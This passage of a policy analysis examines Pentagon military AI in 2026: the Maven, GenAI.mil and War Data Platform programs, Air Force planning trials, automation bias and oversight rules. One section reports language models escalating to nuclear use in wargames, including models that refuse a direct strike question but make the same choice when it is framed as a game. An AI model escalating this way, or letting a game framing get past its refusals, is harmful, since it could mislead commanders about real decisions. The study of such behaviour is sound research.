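The other evidence on civilian harm comes from Maven's early years. In November, five days after the Pentagon renamed the office, Shabibi published *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an investigation of early AI targeting in Somalia. He worked with the monitoring group Airwars, which published its own version as *Maven's dawn* (2026). Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI targeting, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, as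 its advocates say it does.

The rise is weak evidence that AI caused the deaths, because Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and American forces then struck far more often. But Shabibi's finding still counts against the claim that AI makes war cleaner, because its proponents have had nine years to publish supporting data.

### GenAI.mil

Five months after GenAI.mil opened, Stanley reported more than 1.2 million users, about 40% of the three million people it is meant for. Those users had deployed over 60,000 AI agents through a part of the site called Agent Factory.

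Stanley did not say what makes someone a "user". The word could mean a person who logs in every day or one who opened an account in January, used it once and never came back. The testimony includes no figure for daily or weekly use, which the CDAO could presumably get easily from its server logs.

Two numbers suggest that deeper use is limited. More than 30,000 people had received training, which is about one user in forty. The 60,000 agents come to one for every twenty users, and many of them may be saved instructions that somebody tried once. People can learn to use a chatbot without a course, so the training figure doesn't show that the rest are using it badly.

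The tasks Stanley described are searching the U.S. Code to meet legislative requirements and getting "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". The search could save days for a staff officer who has to find every statute relevant to a report to Congress, and the officer can look up each citation before relying on it. Legal guidance during an operation is riskier because there may be no time to check the model's answer, for example when a soldier asks whether a damaged ambulance is still a protected vehicle.

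Stanley said the agents improve effectiveness and reduce costs, but he gave no measurements of either. The office could measure the effect without much difficulty by giving a few hundred staff the same memo to write, letting half of them use GenAI.mil, and having experts grade the memos without knowing which were written with it. Commercial models are good enough that the tool very likely helps with drafting, summarizing and writing code, but nobody knows how much time it saves the Pentagon after people have corrected its mistakes.

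GenAI.mil is past the prototype stage as a service, because it is open to the whole workforce and runs every day. Account numbers don't show whether the department has come to depend on it.

### The War Data Platform

The War Data Platform is the least visible of the three systems, and the other two increasingly rely on it. It is meant to give military and intelligence staff one agreed version of the department's data, so that a planner and a supply officer who ask how many missiles are in a depot get the same answer.

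The War Data Platform grew out of Advana, which spread far beyond the comptroller's office. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* called Advana a "victim of its own success" because of that spread. Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said that Advana had accumulated tools and applications that may not have served the whole department. The Pentagon split Advana into three programs. Stanley said in May that the older Advana environment keeps financial management and the audit, while the War Data Platform serves fighting units and intelligence.

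The platform supported the Iran campaign, where it exchanged data with GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patient evacuations. It also runs inside a system that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. People doing this work need correct data every day.

In September the Pentagon announced that the platform had received an "unmodified SOC-1 Type 2 opinion". A SOC 1 report covers only the controls at a service provider that could affect its customers' financial statements, so Newsroom America's headline about a "clean audit opinion" makes the result sound more impressive than it is. "Type 2" means the auditors tested whether the controls worked over several months, and "unmodified" means they had no serious reservations. They might check, for instance, that only authorized staff can change a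 ledger entry, or that every payment the Navy sends to the platform arrives once and in full.

This is a solid result, and it helps the department toward its goal of passing a full financial audit by 2028. It is also slightly odd, because financial management is the part that was supposed to stay with Advana. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon is using the new name for the whole family of systems.

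The opinion does not cover whether the platform's military data is accurate. Auditors of this kind do not check whether a database still lists a school as part of a naval base. Errors like that are closer to what Mapes was worried about when he warned that the department's AI depends on its data. The leaked accounts of Minab describe the failure he had in mind, in which one system held old information and the correction was in another system that nobody had linked to it. Stanley has the same complaint about the department's business software, much of which was never designed to share data.

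The War Data Platform is in use, but the office is still rebuilding it. Stanley's claim is true of the parts that carry logistics and financial data today, but not yet of the "single source of truth", which is still a goal, and a distant one if the reports about Minab are accurate.

### How far there is to go

Stanley's claim is true of all three systems if it means only that people use them for real work. It doesn't describe the whole office, which was still running early projects such as Agent Network, and his own remarks from 2026 are among the best evidence of this. He made his "absolutely terrifying" remark in the same talk in which he boasted about the strikes on Iran. At another event, he urged troops to experiment with AI agents, telling them to "go break stuff, make it better".

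The office can now choose a supplier in days instead of months, but software also needs an authority to operate, and Stanley called that approval one of the "clear bottlenecks". In September he estimated that the whole process, from the first public call for proposals to the authority to operate, "could be 18 months". The office was piloting the use of AI to speed up the approvals.

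## Trials of AI in military decisions

The SIO used to promise "decision advantage", which is much easier to test than "decisive military superiority". The US Air Force has been testing decision advantage since April 2025 in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The SIO doesn't run these experiments, but they are some of the best public evidence on that earlier promise because they compared trained military staff with AI tools on similar problems.

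### The DASH experiments

Most of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during operations and decide which aircraft should handle each task. For each experiment, the Air Force brought the crews to Las Vegas for two weeks, along with programmers from several companies and from its own software team. The programmers wrote tools for one step of the crews' job and kept revising them as the crews tried them out.

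In DASH 1, that step was working out what a crew could do about something on the screen, such as an enemy launcher or a unit that needed supplies. The tool had to list actions that were possible, allowed by the rules and worth taking. In DASH 2, the step was choosing a weapon for a target. In DASH 3, it was producing whole courses of action, which are plans that also cover support such as refueling and suppressing air defenses. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH combined the three steps.

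The figures below come from official releases. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers DASH 1, and *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) covers DASH 2. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers DASH 3, and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) covers MASH. Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force command and control wing.

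| Trial | Speed and number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; software errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options as people alone | Accuracy "on par" with people; one tool was 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of people's |
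| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's team did five or six tasks in the time of one | No overall figure |

The gain in speed is real. Crews in DASH 1 worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software, a weakness in the design that means practice could account for part of the gain. But practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times quicker in a fortnight.

It is less clear how much faster the software is once someone has checked its output. Robert Claude, a general on the project, said that in DASH 2 people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster. If an officer spent one minute checking each of the ten plans, the whole job would take a little over ten minutes, or about a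 minute per plan instead of more than five. That fivefold gain would still be very good, but checking would take up nearly all of the time.

The officer also has to check the plans, because some of them would not have worked. Claude said the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that was wrong for the weather, and an inexperienced planner could easily miss one. His account is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's statement that the software was as accurate as people, unless the people were also making many mistakes.

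The Pentagon added that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the tool's validity from 70% to more than 90%. That may well be true, since the programmers had only two weeks, but the tool did not achieve that rate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of one company's solutions were invalid, its tool would have given the crew more than 1,800 invalid ones. The number of options is a poor measure of help because a commander needs only a few good ones.

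### Who judged the plans

DASH 3's result is the most impressive and needs the most careful interpretation. The Air Force scored the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Henley does not identify the judges, define a "viable" plan, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. She also does not say how many participants or plans there were, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected the gap between 97% and 48%.

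The comparison also favors the software because it sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for people in general. Six companies and one military team built tools for DASH 3, and the Air Force has not published the other scores. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told Breaking Defense about other limits. He had deliberately given people problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange radio signal. Most of them knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to absorb and an hour to solve the problems. They also lacked the classified networks and performance data they normally use, so they worked with unclassified approximations.

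Software does well on that kind of test because it doesn't forget details it has read. The company that scored 97% had also prepared carefully, cleaning up every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form its tool could use. This is a legitimate way to build a good tool, but a wartime staff may not have time to clean up the data first. The experimenters also supplied weather information by hand, telling crews when an airfield had closed.

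The result is still useful, because wars produce unfamiliar problems and a tool can help a junior airman with them. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The tools were also early ones, and commercial models have improved a great deal since September 2025. But the trial supports only the narrow claim that good software with clean data can draft plans faster and better than people working outside their specialty. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

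The 2026 trials have so far added little numerical evidence. MASH showed that tools from different companies could pass data to one another through government-owned software, which would make it easier for the Air Force to replace a supplier. Its best-known figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice since then. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was "ongoing".

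Another DASH followed in July, a date taken from a photograph in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). The article includes praise from several officers but no performance figures.

### Crises played by language models

An expert can check whether a plan for an airstrike allows enough fuel, but experts often disagree about whether to order the strike at all. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to study how they handle this second kind of question.

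*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports an early trial in which five language models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Those models are long out of date. A second 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with details of the scenario.

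Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention, then chose an action, which did not have to match.
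4. The game revealed both actions at once. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once by a model's deliberate choice and twice by accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

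Deadlines changed behavior sharply. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost every one against the other models. With a time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the time against those models. Testing only open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

The rules explain some of the violence. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that made concessions would tend to lose territory. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including a gambler fond of dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win would probably have escalated too. But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 held back for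 long stretches under the same rules.

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the data company Scale AI asked eight models for advice instead. They wrote 151 short scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options. They recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

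Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games rather than single decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. The models therefore chose nuclear use more often per decision in Payne's games than as advisers, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The calculation is rough because one nuclear strike makes another more likely.

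For anyone using a model as an adviser, the inconsistency is at least as worrying as the aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

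Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game, played by nine language models, in which two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium". Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

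That last result is a good reason to be cautious about all such simulations. If a model plays along because it is in a game, its moves may be a poor guide to what it would tell a real headquarters. A model in real use would also have intelligence reports, operator instructions and the option of suggesting something not on a list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. The study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have threatened nuclear war less often.

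The simulations show that test results from one setting are a poor guide to how a model will behave under a deadline, in another language or on a second attempt. The Pentagon would need to test its own systems many times, set up as its staff use them. The simulations do not show that a Pentagon chatbot would push a president toward nuclear war.

### Do people catch the errors?

Pentagon officials usually answer worries about bad AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This safeguard's value depends on how often that person notices the AI's mistakes. Psychologists have for decades studied "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence.

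Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

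Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had people pair weapons with enemy targets, a task closer to DASH 2. Correct advice made people faster, but wrong advice made their choices worse, especially when the software recommended a choice, as most of the DASH tools do, rather than only organizing the information.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little were prone to rely on it too much, and those with the most struck a better balance between the two. The participants were members of the public, so the exact pattern may not hold for officers. But most GenAI.mil users probably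 have only a little experience, since few have had any training.

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had very little time to question the classification.

The Air Force could cheaply measure how well crews catch a tool's mistakes by planting known errors in its plans and counting how many the crews find. The published DASH results include no such count. Henley reports instead that trust in the tools "steadily increased" during DASH 3, and quotes a lieutenant whose trust grew although some of the plans were only "about 80% solutions". Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, likewise treats operators' comfort with AI agents as necessary to the Air Force's plans. But comfort is only useful if it matches the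 tool's reliability. A tool that is right 97% of the time produces about one bad plan in 33, and a planner who has just approved 32 good ones is probably less suspicious of the next.

Checking AI recommendations may also get harder. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a possible shift in which the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". A person who sees only the finished list has to find weak points that someone who helped build the plan would already know.

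### From faster decisions to winning

Ohlund said that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would last just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by about 7%. The Air Force is right to work on the other steps, as it did in MASH, but even if a complete plan took only ten minutes, aircraft would still need hours to reach their targets and the supply of missiles would be no larger.

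The bigger gap in these trials is the lack of an opponent. Military superiority is relative, and a rival with similar software may speed up just as much. The rival will also adapt. If enemy officers learn that an American tool ranks targets by their radar signals, they can switch off their real radars and set up cheap transmitters in empty fields. The tool might then produce plans that are well made but aimed at decoys.

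In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side against a force with much better sensors and computers. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the other side could not intercept them, then sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. One exercise proves little about today's AI, but a test against a fixed scenario would never have exposed the force's vulnerability to these tactics.

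Data and communications would also be worse in a major war, because an enemy would jam radio links, attack satellites and try to plant false reports. A unit that can't reach a distant server can't use the planning tool on it, and if its staff have stopped planning by hand, they may be slower than they were before the tool arrived. The mobile computing units in the 2027 budget request would help, if Congress pays for them.

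A convincing trial would have two sides, both trying to win. The organizers would assign the AI tools to one side at random and repeat the contest often enough to separate the software's effect from the commanders' skill. Partway through, they would cut communication links and corrupt some of the data. They would judge the results by losses and completed missions rather than by plans produced per minute. Even a clear win for the side with AI would show an advantage only against that opponent and in that kind of war.

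The Air Force's July 2026 scenario included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Ohlund said the experiments were "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" and drawing on game theory. The SIO's simulation project, Ender's Foundry, could host a trial with two competing sides.

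## Rules, oversight and disclosure

Neither Stanley's statement nor the rest of the release that Newsroom America carried mentions testing, human judgment or accountability. Like the missing promise of trust, these omissions are weak evidence about policy, because the Pentagon's rules are in directives, presidential memos and statutes. Trump began changing some of those rules in June, five months before the renaming.

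### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that act by themselves is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Hicks approved the current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

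The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the 2023 revision. Senior officials generally must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Cyber weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Michael, one of the officials who must approve development, is also responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

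The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. An officer who sends a drone to hunt enemy radars over open sea might exercise enough judgment by setting the area, the time limit and the type of target, but might need to approve every shot if the drone were over a town.

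That flexibility is sensible, but it makes the standard hard to enforce. In one of Just Security's examples, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The commander chose the formation, but it is unclear whether that choice still covers a lone tank hiding in a wood, or who is responsible if the drones attack something else.

The 2023 revision of the directive added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to manage that process. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

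A bigger gap for the SIO is that the directive covers only weapon systems. A person using Maven still picks the target and orders the strike, so the missile fired is not an autonomous weapon, however much that person relied on the software. Maven can therefore influence thousands of strikes without triggering the senior review, though the law of war still applies to each strike. Agent Network is harder to classify because its agents are meant to help with everything up to "kill chain execution". According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall in the directive's categories.

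### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memo required several other documents too, and the ones that matter most here had these deadlines:

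- By 3 September, Hegseth had to issue the updated directive. The budget office and an interagency committee on national security systems had to issue a policy on how agencies govern their use of AI in those systems, including what they must report.
- By 3 October, Hegseth and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI. They also had to develop a joint strategy for managing its risks.

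It is unclear whether Hegseth met the September deadline. Nobody seems to have reported a new version of the directive by early December, but he could have signed one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, so some legislators should know. Congress later added a similar duty for waivers, in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Neither duty guarantees public disclosure.

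A week after the memo, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". That phrase describes Maven well, and covering such systems in the directive would bring its safeguards closer to the software that the office runs.

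He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into harming civilians in a country that hosts American forces, hoping its government would then restrict the use of its bases or airspace. The risk of losing an important airfield over a single error is a purely military reason to test carefully. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. There is no public sign of a reply.

The June memo also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memo doesn't use the word "sovereign", but this rule is probably the closest thing to a binding definition of it. The rule fits the reading of "sovereign" as government-run better than the reading that requires owning the model. Claude seems to have already met most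 of this requirement, because Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a deployed copy.

### What remains of "responsible AI"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff understand how a system works and can examine its methods and data. "Governable" means, among other things, that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon issued a department-wide strategy for putting the principles into practice in 2022, and the CDAO published a toolkit for project teams in 2023.

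No public order seems to have withdrawn the principles. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 applies them to weapons and assigns the CDAO to turn them into requirements engineers can test. That job still belongs to the SIO, at least until a new version of the directive changes that.

The department's leaders are less enthusiastic about the idea, though. Hegseth presented the part of his January strategy that contains the "any lawful use" order as a clarification of "Responsible AI", but he did not replace the five principles. A program manager who read both the 2020 principles and the 2026 strategy could reasonably conclude that the principles still applied but that senior officials would not ask about them.

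The clearest loss came when Trump's June memo rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, such as removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework also required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact systems before using them, keep an inventory of those systems, and train the people who ran them.

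*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the new memo of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. This is a little too dismissive, because the memo does set safety goals. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. "Controllability", for instance, means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But these goals are general, while the framework they replaced had specific prohibitions and procedures. EPIC's criticism will look much stronger if the policy due in September is equally general or never appears.

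The memo's accountability section is also narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, mostly those of Americans. It doesn't assign responsibility for a mistaken strike abroad. Military law and the ordinary chain of command cover that, as they did before AI.

### Duties that a new name does not change

The office's legal basis is section 238 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which requires the Pentagon to have a senior official who coordinates its work on AI. That official must speed up the development and fielding of AI and work with others on ethical and legal policies for using it in operations. Stanley's mission statement covers only development and fielding.

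The office is also still responsible for data, although it has dropped "Digital" from its title and data from its description of itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 903 of the 2020 act gives the department's chief data officer the main responsibility for providing "common, usable, Defense-wide data sets". In his August 2025 memo, Feinberg moved the office within the Pentagon but promised to preserve its statutory responsibilities.

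The defense authorization act for 2026 also required the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to oversee how the department assesses AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a framework that the whole department can use. It is unclear how far this work has got. The framework could be one of the office's most useful products, because combatant commands currently have no obvious common standard for deciding whether a new language model is good enough to replace the one they use.

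The same act created a committee to study the future of advanced AI, including systems that match or exceed human abilities at most tasks. Congress has therefore asked the Pentagon to plan for something close to what researchers call superintelligence, but it gave the task to this committee rather than to what is now the Super Intelligence Office.

### Who checks the systems

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the most relevant job. Congress created the post in 1983 because it didn't trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The director's staff oversee tests of major systems under realistic conditions, with ordinary troops operating them, and report the results to both Congress and the secretary.

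In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He also ended its use of contractors, who did much of the technical work. His memo said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its 2027 request.

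Some reform seems reasonable, because traditional operational tests can take months to plan, and a model that the supplier replaces every few weeks may be out of date before the test report is finished. But frequent replacement also requires more testing, since each new version can fail in new ways. A smaller office could manage if it had automated most of its tests, but Hegseth's memo didn't require that automation before the cuts.

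The SIO can do some testing itself. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Leadership*, a page from before the renaming, David Jin used to lead a division for AI assessment and assurance, which developed the department's approach to evaluating language models. He later led the rollout of GenAI.mil and became acting deputy for office software. His experience is useful to a team that deploys chatbots to three million people, but it can't replace an outside check, because the office's leaders also want their products to succeed.

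Two other bodies audit the department's AI work, and they mostly look at management. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, even though many of its components were already buying it. Its later findings on the AI workforce and on linking command systems also concerned management. These problems are real, but solving them would not require measuring how often Maven mislabels a building. The Congressional Research Service suggested in December 2025 that Congress could ask the auditors for an independent analysis of how the department manages AI. It is unclear whether Congress did.

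The department's inspector general can investigate programs from inside. In June 2020 the inspector general's staff found that military components and contractors had not consistently applied basic security measures, such as strong passwords, to the data behind AI projects. Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with his counterparts at more than a dozen other agencies. Neither body seems to have published an audit of Maven's performance in Iran, though the deaths at the Minab school are an obvious reason for one.

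### The defense bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of this into law. In the draft defense authorization bill it finished on 10 June, the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specified what a system must have to meet that standard. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

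After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could use those records to see whether a model had proposed the target, what evidence the model had used, and whether an analyst had already rejected the target. The bill would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses, much as airlines collect reports of planes that almost collided. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than accidents, and engineers can learn from them without anyone dying.

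The committee would also write Directive 3000.09's review process into statute. This matters more than it did a year ago, because Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements, but only those that are not in statute. It is unclear whether the board would try to waive the directive's requirements, since the directive has its own waiver procedure.

Under the bill, the test office would have to show that these systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Air Force's published experiments did not include this kind of trial. Such trials would be slow and expensive, and the Pentagon wants to fund the office at a third of its old budget. If Congress passes the requirement without restoring the money, systems will probably either wait a long time for testing or be tested only superficially.

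The committee behind the bill urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. Its Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also took provisions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but still allow it to help choose nuclear targets.

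The committee's draft is not binding, and it is unclear how many of its provisions will survive. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final act.

### The missing names

Before the renaming, anyone could look up who ran the office's main programs. The old leadership page had biographies of nine officials, including the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform and four deputies for fighting units, intelligence, office software and policy. By the week of 24 November, only Stanley and Mapes were listed.

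Vincent asked the Pentagon who was directing Maven. The old page named Colonel Molly Solsbury, an Army intelligence officer, but an anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer had the job. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm her role or identify a successor, and didn't provide an updated account of the office's structure and leaders.

Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer, who now runs an AI startup, told Vincent that "reorganizing is normal" and that new teams are entitled to make their own mark. But he added that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail", and that removing the information makes a difficult transition harder. He and others said that companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official warned that without transparency, the military could misuse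 AI or apply it to the wrong problems.

The critics are more persuasive about the public and small companies that have never worked with the Pentagon than about troops or Congress, because troops can presumably find the right person through internal directories and a congressional committee can demand a name. The biographies also contained information that is hard to get elsewhere, including that two of the three deputies in charge of mission areas, Davey Gibian and Rob Malpass, had worked for Palantir. Voters and rival suppliers would want to know about such connections, though they are no evidence of wrongdoing, since people who understand this software have to learn about it somewhere.

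The missing names may have an innocent explanation. The department had said the transition would take several weeks, and its staff were still changing the website when Vincent wrote. Several of the posts may have been empty, as her source suggested. Officials may also have worried about the safety of people whose software helps choose targets, though the spokespersons don't seem to have said so.

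None of these is a good explanation for the refusal to answer a simple question. The old page listed Jin as an "acting" deputy, so the office already had a way to label temporary appointments. The Pentagon had also released a February 2025 chart of the office's structure through its freedom of information reading room, which suggests that it did not consider the structure secret at the time. A website redesign could easily explain a short delay, but it will be a much weaker explanation if the names are still missing in the spring. No newer reports on the dispute seem to have appeared by early December.

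### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks recorded that agreement.

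Other accounts were vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could refer to any civilian or military use.

Taken literally, Bessent's version may require more than the Pentagon's own rules do. Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to select and attack a target without further human input if someone exercised appropriate judgment beforehand. Whether that person was "involved" in the decision depends on how broadly the word is read. A broad reading would allow almost anything, because a human switches on every weapon at some point. A strict reading would require a person to approve each target, and the department would then have to rewrite the directive, including whatever changes Hegseth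 had made to it since June.

The two countries have put a narrower commitment in writing before. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. That commitment was not a treaty either, and neither side could inspect the other's command systems to check it, but officials on both sides could quote the published wording. An American officer who wanted to know what the Shenzhen talks required of the SIO would have only Bessent's recollection.
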